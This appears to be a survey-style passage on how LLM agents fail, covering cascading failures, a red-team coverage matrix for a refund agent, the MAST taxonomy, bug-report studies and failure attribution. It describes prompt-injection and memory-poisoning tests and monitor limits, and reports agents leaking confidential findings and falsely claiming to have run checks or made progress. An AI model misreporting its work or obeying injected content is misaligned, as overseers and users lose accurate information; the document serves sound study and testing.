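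In a cascading failure, a single fault or malicious event spreads through connected agents, and their automatic actions multiply the harm. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example from network defence. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat its alert as authoritative and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network, causing an outage although nobody attacked the organization. The later agents would respond the same way whether the first alert was the model's own error or was planted by an attacker.

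The entry therefore concerns how a fault spreads, regardless of where it started. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a security company, lists a hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory entry and a corrupted tool response as possible starting points. An investigator needs a second label for the origin, because repairing the detection agent is a different job from limiting what the other agents may do in response to its output. Adversa AI, another security company, says such faults spread partly because agents communicate in natural language. Conventional software can often contain an error at the boundary between two programs, but a malformed message from one agent easily becomes the next agent's input.

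There is less evidence for cascading failures than for some other entries. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries, but none for this one. A separate OWASP project that scores agent risks ranks cascading failures third of ten, based on expert judgement of severity rather than a count of incidents.

### Turning a list into a coverage matrix

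A coverage matrix is a table that records which failure modes a team has tested and how. Microsoft suggests asking whether each mode can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. The company also recommends mandatory tests for four of the new modes in any agent that handles live data or outside input. The four modes are visual attacks, session context contamination, capability disclosure and goal hijacking.

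For the refund agent, part of the matrix might look like this, with invented results:

| Mode or route | Can it occur here? | Test | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes, through customers' emails | An email asks for a harmless code word in the reply | Harness marks customer text as untrusted | 2 failures in 50 runs |
| Memory poisoning | Yes, the agent writes its own notes | An email states a false shop rule; a new session checks whether the agent applies it | Validation of new notes | 0 failures in 50 runs; rule stored in 9, never retrieved |
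| Capability disclosure | Yes, through replies to customers | A customer asks about internal rules | Filter on outgoing messages | 6 failures in 50 runs |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | No, there is only one agent | None | None | Review if the shop adds an agent |
| Email to memory to payment | Yes | A planted note names the wrong order; a later session handles the refund | Order status checked before payment | Not tested |

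The memory poisoning row has no failures, but it should still worry the team because validation let the false rule through nine times. The agent did no harm only because it never looked the rule up. The email assistant's six misses had the same cause. These runs would count as passes if the matrix recorded only whether the attack succeeded, so the team should also note where each attack stopped. Recording the number of runs gives the team the denominator that Microsoft's post lacks.

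The test in the last row covers a whole route. Separate tests of injection, memory and payments could all pass even though the combination fails, for instance if the payment tool accepts any order number that comes from memory. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal session contamination or trust escalation between agents, and that finding them requires multi-step attacks on the complete system.

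Existing tools do only part of this work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* found that PyRIT, a program that automates attacks on AI systems, handles multi-turn attacks, scoring and logging well but is weak at tracking an agent's state, simulating attacks on the coordination between agents, and analysing behaviour over long periods. A team using PyRIT would probably have to build its own test for the route from email to payment, with a check of the memory between the two sessions.

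## MAST: how teams of agents fail

Red teams look for what an attacker can make an agent do, but agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. In a multi-agent system, several agents split up a task, such as one writing code and another reviewing it, and each relies partly on what the others report. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent in popular open-source multi-agent systems, each on its own benchmark. They sorted the failures into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies have adopted.

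### From 150 trajectories to 14 modes

Six experts read about 150 trajectories from five systems without a list of failures to look for. The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts described every problem they saw, compared and merged their descriptions, and stopped when further reading turned up nothing new. This method, called grounded theory, bases the categories on observed failures, but it also limits them to failures that occurred in those five systems.

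Three annotators then labelled five trajectories independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, on 15 trajectories in all, and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds. That is high, but the annotators had just spent ten hours settling the definitions together, so they should agree more than newcomers would. A further round on two systems and two benchmarks not used to build the taxonomy gave a kappa of 0.79, which is better evidence that the labels work on other systems and benchmarks.

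The researchers used an LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, to label the full dataset, giving it the definitions and some examples labelled by people. It matched the experts on 94 per cent of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is the better guide because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most modes are absent from most runs. The judge found 77 per cent of the modes the experts marked, and about one in six of the modes it reported was wrong.

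The dataset has 1,642 trajectories from seven systems, but AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supply 83 per cent of them. The models are mostly from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another 200 runs used CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, and the judge found needlessly repeated steps in 196 of those. The overall shares therefore depend heavily on which systems and models the dataset includes.

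### The three groups

The first group, system design issues, covers failures caused by the system's structure, its prompts or the way it manages the conversation. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in information flow between agents while they work. Task verification covers stopping too early or checking results badly.

| Group | Mode | Share of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 |
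| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5 |
| | Step repetition | 15.7 |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Unaware of termination conditions (not recognizing when to stop) | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | 2.2 |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Task derailment | 7.4 |
| | Information withholding | 0.85 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
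| | Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2 |
| Task verification | Premature termination | 6.2 |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2 |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1 |

The shares add up to 100, so they are shares of all the labels the judge assigned. They don't give the percentage of runs with each problem.

Several modes help an error to spread. An agent that fails to ask for clarification fills the gap with a guess, which the next agent receives as information. When an agent withholds or ignores a message, a correction may never take effect. The two verification modes let a wrong result through at the point where the system was supposed to catch it. These two make up 17.3 per cent of labels, while withholding and ignoring together make up less than 3 per cent. Reasoning–action mismatch, where an agent reasons towards one action and then takes another, is more common than any one of these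 modes. Its place in the second group is odd because it needs only one agent.

### A fix that never reached the planner

One of the published trajectories comes from HyperAgent, a system for repairing software. Its Planner assigns work to a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it, and an Executor that runs tests. The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts.

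1. The Navigator found the relevant code and worked out a possible fix, which was to update a slider's value and then redraw the figure.
2. Its message to the Planner contained the code it had found but not the fix.
3. Later in the run, the Executor returned some test output and remarked that it was "just an example".
4. The Planner thanked the Executor for running the test and proceeded as if the tests had passed.

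At step 2 the team lost a potentially useful idea, and the Planner could not know it was missing. Step 4 did more damage because an illustration of what a test might print became a test result in the Planner's context, where every later decision could rely on it. In dependability engineering terms, the Executor's failure was an external fault for the Planner, and a careful reading of one sentence would have stopped it.

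Cemri and colleagues use this run as an example of information withholding and of disobeying a role. In another HyperAgent run, on a bug in the code checker Pylint, the Navigator again worked out a fix but reported only the code, and they use that run as an example of reasoning–action mismatch. The labels are defensible, but the behaviour is nearly the same in both runs, so the tiny share for withholding may reflect the labelling as much as the agents' behaviour.

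MAST also has no label for where a problem began. The public dataset, *MAD*, marks each run yes or no for each of the 14 modes. If a run has both a withheld message and a faulty check, the labels do not show which came first or whether one led to the other. Tracing the error still requires reading the trajectory.

### Failed verification as a route for errors

Cemri and colleagues found that many of the checkers in these systems often looked only at whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks. ChatDev, which simulates a software company, produced a chess program that broke when run. The program had passed ChatDev's review phases because no check compared it with the rules of chess.

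The same thing can happen between the stages of a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later stages committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and each handover made the forecast look better supported than it was.

Some errors would escape even a diligent checker. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof about monitors that read only a system's own record. If two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, the monitor must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Similarly, no checker could tell from the refund run's trajectory alone that the database had swapped the two statuses. Detecting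 the swap would take outside evidence, such as the returned parcel.

The strongest numbers on verification come from single agents. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to agents that diagnosed outages in cloud software, using scenarios from IBM's benchmark ITBench. Of all the modes, incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs most sharply:

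| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification (%) | Successful runs with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 83 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94 | 50 |

Step repetition, the most common mode in the original dataset, occurred in more of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs (71 per cent) than its failed ones (59 per cent), so it was not a warning sign of failure. An engineer investigating an outage often has good reason to check the same measurement twice.

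In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 310 runs, about 100 for each model. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure but also list it among the flaws from which a run can recover. Both descriptions fit the data. Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5 per cent of the root causes on average. If about a quarter of its runs failed, roughly four in ten runs with an incorrect verification still succeeded.

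Another reason not to read the table as cause and effect is that part of the link between this mode and failure comes from how the mode is defined. An agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and submits it has, almost by definition, verified incorrectly. The link is much weaker in the original MAST data, though those cover very few runs. For ChatDev, the percentages correspond to 2 of 10 successful runs and 5 of 20 failed ones.

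Sebin and colleagues also counted the distinct failure modes per failed run and found 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as a cascade, in which a small mismatch between reasoning and action leads the agent away from its instructions and finally off the task. That is plausible, but a count of modes cannot establish it, since a weak model could also make five unrelated mistakes. They recommend that software outside the model require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish, and this advice holds whether or not the mistakes are connected.

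### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent teams to organizations, where a bad structure can cause serious failures even when the members are capable. To test whether structure matters, they kept the models fixed and changed two systems.

In AG2, where agents solve maths problems together, the MAST researchers first added a verification section to the prompt. They then tried a new structure with a solver, a coder and a verifier, in which only the verifier could end the discussion. In ChatDev, they rewrote the role descriptions so that only senior agents could close a conversation. They also changed the structure to send work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the work satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds.

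| System and test | Original (% correct) | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths problems | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | 84.25 | 89.0 | 88.83 |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding test | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, is a rise from 8 to 13 programs out of 32. Chance could explain a difference of that size, and the paper reports no repeated runs for ChatDev. The AG2 results are more reliable because the team repeated those experiments six times, but there the new structure made no significant difference with GPT-4. Sebin and colleagues, who include several of the MAST researchers, later cited improvements of up to 53 per cent from structural changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others what has happened so far.

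These experiments show that design matters when the model stays the same. They say little about what a much better model would do. Only AG2 ran with two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its original version scored about the same with both. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, later ran Magentic-One, one of the seven systems in the MAST dataset, with a weaker and a stronger configuration of newer models:

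| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning effort (% solved) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 18.0 | 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 21.3 | 51.3 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5 | 98.3 |

The comparison changes the model and the reasoning effort together, so it can't separate their effects. Still, the gains of 26 to 44 points are far larger than any Cemri and colleagues got by redesigning a system. On customer service, hardly any failures remained for a redesign to fix.

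The best evidence for the other side comes from Jha and colleagues, who also changed the design but kept the same model. Their baseline was an ordinary agent loop, in which the model decided what to investigate and kept track of its own findings. In the new design, a conventional program chose which component to examine next and stored the conclusions, while the model judged one component at a time as healthy, a symptom or the origin of the fault. When a judgement changed, the program had the model reconsider neighbouring components in light of the change. This let the system correct early mistakes that would otherwise have affected everything that followed.

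With the redesign, GPT-5.1's score for naming the right component in most of three attempts rose from 8.6 to 86.1 out of 100. When the new procedure was only described in the agent's prompt, GPT-5.1 consistently named just 2.9 per cent of the root causes, so the improvement depended on moving the bookkeeping out of the model. Gemini 3 Flash, which did much better than GPT-5.1 in the ordinary loop, improved less with the redesign, from 74.3 to 92.1.

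So design can make a very large difference, even with models much newer than those in the MAST dataset. The stronger claim that some of these failures will persist however good the models become is still a conjecture. The smaller gain for Gemini 3 Flash is compatible with the opposite view, that a better model depends less on the software around it.

### Agents that serve different principals

The systems in MAST work for one user, and their agents usually share a workspace. But when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, each has its own principal (the person or organization it acts for) and holds documents, passwords and instructions that the other cannot see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 2,500 runs of such systems in 488 scenarios, from legal work to price negotiations. The agents used recent models,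 including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and could reach one another only by message.

The resulting taxonomy has 20 modes in four categories. Discovery and delegation covers agents that never find or ask the colleague who could help. Grounding covers false beliefs about what the other side holds and records that don't match. The third category is verification, and the fourth is conduct, which includes leaks, collusion and obeying a private instruction against the evidence. Seven of the 20 modes have no counterpart in MAST. Two others have a different meaning here, most clearly information withholding. Withholding a useful fact from teammates is a failure, but a negotiator should withhold the principal's lowest acceptable price and fails by revealing it.

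One scenario resembles the refund run. An agent for an online marketplace held $428 while a buyer and a seller disputed a delivery. The seller's agent claimed that the parcel's destination matched the postcode on the order. The seller's record showed a different postcode, but the marketplace's agent could not see that record. The marketplace's agent noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers, and it refused to pay the seller. But it accepted the claim about the postcode, so it also refused to refund the buyer. Without a shared workspace where it could open the seller's record, it would have had to demand proof of the postcode.

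Agents also spread false claims when they have no conflict of interest. In one test, only one agent had web access, and its built-in browsing tool returned a refusal. The agent concluded that it had no access and told another agent so, without trying the command line, which would have worked. The team failed a task that this agent could have completed.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent refetched a source or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. They relied on automated tagging with human checks, so they may have missed some, and they make no claim about how often each failure occurs. Agents did verify when the procedure required it. One handover of a trained model required a numerical comparison of the files. The first version failed, and the receiving agent approved the release only after later versions matched exactly. A single score for the final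 result can also hide these problems. In one negotiation, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential findings about an incident.

Three MAST modes are missing from the new taxonomy: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that these modes presuppose a shared process. When a team shares one conversation, the whole team can repeat steps, lose the history or start again. Agents with separate contexts don't share a conversation in this way, so if the buyer's agent loses its history, the seller's agent still has its own copy.

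An agent can still repeat itself or lose its history, as single agents did on ITBench, where GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier context in 24 per cent of its runs. The new taxonomy describes agents that keep asking another agent for something after hearing that it is unavailable, and teams that keep asking one another questions without ever submitting a result. It classifies this behaviour as "delegation without integration", so a reader who compared the two taxonomies only by their labels would miss the repetition.

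## Two studies of faults reported in agent software

The MAST researchers read records of agents' runs. Bug reports are another source of evidence. Many open-source agent projects use GitHub, where users report problems in public "issues" and programmers propose code changes in "pull requests". Together, an issue and its fix can show what the user experienced and which code was responsible. A trajectory rarely identifies the responsible code. Two studies from 2026 classified faults from such records, and both found that many failures in agent software have ordinary causes, such as an incompatible library or a change in an outside service. Neither study can show how common these causes are compared with bad reasoning, because bad reasoning is much less likely to end up in a public bug report.

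### 385 faults from 40 projects

For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues searched GitHub for popular projects related to "AI agents" and chose 40 written in Python. They kept only closed issues and merged pull requests (changes the project has accepted). They filtered these by keyword, then used the model GPT-4.1 to remove entries that were not about bugs, which left 13,602. They drew a random sample of 385 from these to read by hand.

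A sample of 385 is large enough to estimate any share of the 13,602 entries to within about 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, but that margin does not apply to agents in general. Of the 385 faults, 234 come from frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and only 37 come from finished applications. The sample therefore mostly shows what goes wrong for people who build agents.

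Two of the researchers labelled each fault with a type, a symptom and a root cause. The symptom is roughly what dependability engineers call the failure, and the root cause explains how the fault came about. This produced 34 fault types in four groups, which the paper calls dimensions:

| Dimension | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition and orchestration | 86 | An agent in the AutoGen framework had no proper way of stopping |
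| Tools and integration | 67 | A coding agent sent empty values where a tool expected structured ones |
| Perception, context and memory | 62 | The CAMEL framework recorded wrong times when it wrote to memory |
| Runtime environment and reliability | 155 | AutoGen looked for files that did not exist when it ran on Apple processors |

The four counts add up to 370 rather than 385, the symptom counts to 352 and the root causes to 361. The paper does not explain these gaps. Some sampled entries may not have been faults, since GPT-4.1's filtering matched human judgement in only about 85 per cent of a test sample. Others may have described no clear symptom. The missing 15 faults could not change which dimension is the largest, but a percentage from this study may be based on any of several totals.

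How the researchers divided the categories matters more. An earlier version of the paper had 37 fault types in five dimensions, with 87 faults in the runtime environment, 83 in cognition and orchestration, and 67 in reliability and observability. The revised version apparently merged the runtime and reliability dimensions, which turned the runtime group's narrow lead over cognition into a clear one.

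The most common root cause, at 28.0 per cent, is a data schema mismatch, where one part of the software produces data in a form that the next part can't accept. For instance, a model may return a sentence when the program needs a number. Dependency drift is second, at 21.9 per cent. Agent software relies on many outside libraries and services, and it can break when one of them changes. The refund agent would break in this way if the payment service renamed the order number field and rejected every call that used the old name.

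These faults belong mostly to the framework and system software layers in Lin and Zhang's stack, so the study supports their advice to look below the model. It can't support that advice for hardware or power, because faults there would seldom lead to a merged change in the project's code.

The paper gives no measure of agreement for the fault labels, so it is hard to know how well a newcomer would reproduce the 34 types. The two readers worked through the sample in batches of 25 and settled disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement only on an easier question, whether a repository really contained agent software. Cohen's kappa for that question was 0.32 in the first round and rose to 0.83 after they clarified the criteria.

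### Association rules and propagation

Shah and colleagues also looked for labels that tend to occur together, using a technique called association rule mining. Retailers use it to find products that customers buy together. A rule X → Y means that records with label X often have label Y as well. Two numbers describe such a rule:

support = records with both X and Y / all records

confidence = records with both X and Y / records with X

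One rule links installation errors to dependency drift. Of the 28 faults that appeared as installation errors, 26 had dependency drift as their root cause, which gives the rule a confidence of 0.93. Its support is only about 0.07, because those 26 are a small share of the 385 faults.

A rule can also have high confidence because Y is common. A third number, lift, corrects for this by dividing the confidence by Y's overall share. Dependency drift makes up 21.9 per cent of the root causes, so the lift is 0.93/0.219, or about 4.2. Installation errors had this cause about four times as often as faults in general.

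A developer whose agent won't install therefore has good reason to check the library versions first. The rule is much weaker evidence about how faults spread. Shah and colleagues caution that their rules do not establish causality, but also describe them as showing "recurring cross-component propagation". Propagation would mean that the changed library caused an error, which passed through other components until the installation failed. The rule contains only two labels, with no information about the steps between them or their order.

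The arrow doesn't show that order. Dependency drift was the root cause of about 79 faults, and 26 of those appeared as installation errors, so the reversed rule has a confidence of about 0.33. Both rules describe the same 26 faults and differ only in the group used as the denominator.

The labels are not independent either, because the same two people assigned them from the same report and fix. If a maintainer fixed an installation error by changing a version number, they would naturally record dependency drift as the cause. The rule may partly describe how maintainers usually fix installation errors.

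Broad categories also make rules look stronger. The earlier version of the paper used finer labels and linked installation failures to outdated tools and to version mismatches, each with a confidence of only 0.13. Combining the two labels as dependency drift can greatly raise the confidence without any new evidence about the faults.

Rare labels can produce even higher numbers. The earlier version called the link between invalid login tokens and faulty code for renewing them "near-deterministic", with a confidence of 1.00 and a lift of 181.5. Since lift is the confidence divided by Y's share, that share must be 1/181.5, or about 0.55 per cent, which is two faults in a sample of this size. The rule may be true, and it makes technical sense, but two cases are too few to show that it holds almost every time.

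A single well-documented report can be better evidence of propagation than a rule. In one report from the Haystack framework, a call to a language model timed out, the software retried automatically, and the retries used up the calls the provider allowed. This chain has a known order and a plausible mechanism at each step. Researchers could test whether dependency drift causes installation errors by deliberately installing the changed library, checking whether the error appears, and then restoring the old version. The experiment with flipped bits in model weights used this kind of intervention.

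### The survey of 145 practitioners

Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 people who work with agents, about three quarters of them from industry, to find out whether the fault types matched developers' experience. Each rated how relevant the types were in practice, from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.97, and 74.9 per cent of ratings were 4 or 5. Of the 105 who answered a question about coverage, 88 said the taxonomy included the faults they had encountered.

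The ratings show that the categories are familiar to developers, but not that the researchers labelled the 385 faults correctly or that the association rules are true. Some respondents had contributed to the projects the faults came from, so they were likely to recognize those faults. The number of types fell from 37 to 34 between the two versions of the paper, but both versions report the same ratings, so respondents probably rated the older list.

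When asked which faults were missing, several respondents distinguished output that breaks a required format from output that has the right format but is wrong. A program can detect format errors automatically, but wrong output in the right format may pass unnoticed into later steps, as when an agent reports that code compiled successfully although the automated checks failed. Respondents also named coordination failures between agents, faulty procedures for human approval, and agents that carry on after reaching their goal. Many of these are problems in how an agent behaves and may leave little trace in a bug tracker.

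### Stages, capabilities and sources

Li and colleagues compared failures reported on GitHub with failures reported in research papers. They took 397 failure records from papers and 1,196 from 229 GitHub repositories. No repository supplied more than 8.9 per cent of the GitHub records. Each record describes one occurrence of a failure, so a long GitHub discussion can supply several. The researchers had a language model split each discussion into steps with one fault each, then checked the divisions by hand.

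Each record goes into one cell of a grid. The columns are five stages: the model and its training, understanding the goal, planning, carrying out the work step by step, and composing the final answer. The rows are six capabilities: perception, learning (which includes memory), reasoning, actuation (carrying out actions), self-regulation (monitoring and recovery), and interaction with people or other agents.

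Each failure is assigned a stage and, separately, a capability. The stage is planning if the agent plans to use an unsuitable tool, and execution if it picks the right tool but sends badly formed arguments. The capability is actuation for a badly formed command, reasoning for the choice of a wrong algorithm, and self-regulation for endless repetition of a failed call.

The refund run shows how much an investigator can need to know to assign these labels. The stage is clear, because the model picked order 1128 while carrying out the work. The capability is reasoning if the model read both orders correctly and chose badly, but perception if it misread which order the customer had returned. The trajectory may not show which happened, even if it includes the model's written reasoning. Someone who had only the payment records might reasonably choose actuation.

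Placing a failure in the correct cell isn't enough to identify what needs repair. All three versions of Li and colleagues' failed tool call belong in the execution and actuation cell, and only the source label distinguishes them. The made-up argument is agentic, the outage is non-agentic, and the malformed data that the agent didn't check may be mixed.

The GitHub records in this cell suggest that the distinction is useful in practice. Of the 771 records, 61 per cent were non-agentic and 39 per cent agentic. The researchers inspected 50 and found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten non-agentic cases outside the agent. They had fixed four of the seven agentic cases in the agent itself and the other three by changing configuration, a framework or documentation. Seventeen cases are too few for firm conclusions, and the fix may have influenced how a case was labelled. But they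 do show that a fault in the agent's behaviour can be fixed elsewhere. In the refund run, for example, the shop could have the harness check the order's status without changing the model.

Li and colleagues labelled only ten of the 1,196 GitHub records "mixed". This seems low next to the CASE study of production failures, which found more than one layer involved in 82 per cent of cases. The two studies define their categories differently, and Li and colleagues' method also favours single sources. They split each discussion into single-fault steps before labelling them, which can separate a malformed tool response from the agent's failure to check it. They also used "mixed" only when the agent and its surroundings both contributed materially or the evidence was unclear. The small number is therefore poor evidence that agents and their surroundings rarely fail together.

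### Half of all records in one cell

Of the 1,586 records with a complete position in the grid, 827 (52.1 per cent) are in the cell for execution and actuation. This share depends heavily on the mix of sources. Three quarters of the records come from GitHub, and 64.8 per cent of those are in this cell, compared with 14.1 per cent of the records from the literature. If both sources had equal weight, the share would be about 39 per cent.

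The same contrast runs through the whole grid:

| Label | Literature (%) | GitHub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage: model and training | 30.2 | 6.0 |
| Stage: planning | 24.9 | 5.9 |
| Stage: execution | 30.7 | 77.3 |
| Capability: learning | 19.9 | 4.1 |
| Capability: reasoning | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Capability: actuation | 17.4 | 65.5 |
| Capability: self-regulation | 12.6 | 11.6 |

The gap between sources is even larger for individual failure types. Failures of outside services and tools make up 26.3 per cent of the GitHub records but only 2.8 per cent of those from papers. Planning failures make up 8.1 per cent of the records from papers but only 0.7 per cent (eight cases) of those from GitHub.

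Li and colleagues tested whether a few sources had produced the contrast. They removed the ten largest repositories, limited the number of records from each repository, and merged repeated mentions. The gap in the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points. They also restricted the literature to 22 empirical studies of LLM agents, in case the other papers were too theoretical. The gap in the largest cell was still 52 points.

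So the difference between the two collections is real, but these tests can't explain it because they only reanalyze existing records. If developers seldom report planning failures, removing the largest repositories won't recover the missing reports. Li and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a measure of what each source makes visible and warn against reading them as failure rates.

The literature is also biased. Researchers often run agents on benchmarks with fixed tasks and working tools, which leaves fewer opportunities for an outside service to go down or change. They may also study planning because they find it interesting. So neither column in the table is a neutral sample that can be used to correct the other.

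### Agreement and later studies

For the samples that a second person labelled independently, Cohen's kappa was:

| Records | Source | Stage | Capability | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Literature | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Agreement was highest on the source, which is encouraging because that label bears most directly on repairs. But each record has four labels, and two people who agree on the source may disagree about the stage or the mechanism. The source labels for the full set of papers are also less certain than the sample suggests, because they rely partly on a language model. Li and colleagues therefore don't compare the shares of agentic and non-agentic failures between papers and GitHub.

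The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 also labelled the full dataset. For the failure types on GitHub, its kappa with the first person was 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two people. The first person could draw on suggestions from a language model when choosing labels, while the second worked without them. Those suggestions could have brought the first person's labels closer to DeepSeek-V3.1's, so the higher kappa does not necessarily mean that the model labelled more accurately than the second person.

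Li and colleagues tested the taxonomy on new evidence by applying its categories, unchanged, to 12 studies published between July 2025 and September 2026. Of the 69 failure records in these studies, 68 fitted an existing type. The exception was a case of "context collapse", which might need a type of its own.

This is a good result for coverage, but the test is easy to pass. The taxonomy has 65 types, including a general one for each source, so many unfamiliar failures can fit one of them. By the researchers' own mapping, about two thirds of their records have no counterpart among MAST's 14 modes. A stricter test would have two people classify the new records independently. The new records came only from papers, so the test doesn't show whether the taxonomy covers recent bug reports. The GitHub search ended in August 2025, and both models and agent software have changed greatly since then.

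### Why bug trackers favour visible faults

A failure has to pass several filters before it can appear in a study of bug reports. The invented refund of €90 for the wrong order would probably be lost at one of these steps:

1. Someone has to notice it. The payment tool returned "success", and the agent's final message looked normal.
2. Someone has to report it to the software's developers in public. The customer would complain to the shop, and the shop might blame the model or keep the case private to protect her data.
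3. The researchers' search has to find the report. Li and colleagues searched for terms such as "crash", "timeout" and "invalid output", and a shop owner might simply write that the agent had refunded the wrong headphones.
4. The maintainers have to reproduce the problem. On a second attempt, the model may pick the right order.
5. For the study by Shah and colleagues, the record also has to be a closed issue or an accepted change. Their filtering treated problems that nobody could reproduce as noise. There may also be no faulty line of code to change.

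A fault caused by an incompatible library passes all five filters easily. It produces the same error for many users, prints a message that they can copy into a report, and often has a short fix. Such faults would dominate a bug tracker even if wrong choices by the model were more common in use. Unlike Shah and colleagues, Li and colleagues accept failures without a fix, but each failure still has to pass the first three filters.

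Other studies of bug reports have similar limits. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers only closed issues with confirmed fixes in a framework's core code, and leaves out issues the maintainers had decided not to address. This selection provides good evidence about causes but excludes problems nobody knew how to repair. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), crashes are the most common effect of bugs in agents, at 60.6 per cent on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 47 per cent on GitHub. A crash is hard to overlook, and its error message gives a developer something specific to ask about. For many GitHub bugs, the effect was unknown because the description of the code change did not mention it.

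Quieter failures sometimes reach bug trackers. Of the 3,037 agent issues in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), 255 were bugs triggered by the model's behaviour. In 108 of these, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. In one case, Codex claimed to have run a series of checks, including starting the program and inspecting its network traffic in a browser. In another, Codex was supposed to continue its earlier edits after its context was compacted, but it wrote a new plan and waited for the user.

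So silent errors made up about 42 per cent of the bugs triggered by model behaviour, but less than 4 per cent of all the issues. Crashes were proportionally more common in agents built with the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI than in the finished products Codex and Gemini CLI. This is a reason to be cautious about the sample of Shah and colleagues, because frameworks supply 61 per cent of its faults.

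Records of ordinary use avoid some of these filters. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. A failure could be counted even if nobody had reported it publicly or fixed it. The number of sessions also indicates how much the agents were used, which a collection of bug reports does not.

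The failures in these sessions include misreading what the developer wanted, breaking the developer's rules and giving false accounts of progress. The overall rate of such problems fell over time, but broken rules and false accounts made up a growing share of them. That change would be hard to notice in a bug tracker dominated by installation errors and outages. The method of Tang and colleagues still depends on the first filter, because a developer has to notice a problem before objecting to it. If an agent falsely reports that its tests have passed and the developer believes it, the session contains no objection to count.

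## AgentRx: finding the step from which a run does not recover

A trajectory often contains several mistakes, and the agent may correct some of them before the run fails. Failure attribution is the task of finding the step that caused the failure. AgentRx, a diagnostic program that Microsoft Research released in 2026, looks for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. It generates rules the run should have followed, checks each step against them, and passes the violations to an LLM judge, which picks the step where that failure occurred. This works better than giving the judge only the trajectory, but AgentRx still picks the wrong step in more than 40% of runs in its own benchmark.

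### Who&When and TRAIL

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed how hard this task was for the models of the time. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. For each failure, a model had to name the responsible agent and the decisive step.

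The researchers tried three ways of using an LLM judge. The judge either read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log was most accurate at naming the agent, at 53.5 per cent. Reading step by step was most accurate at finding the step, but scored only 14.2 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for picking a step at random. All three figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

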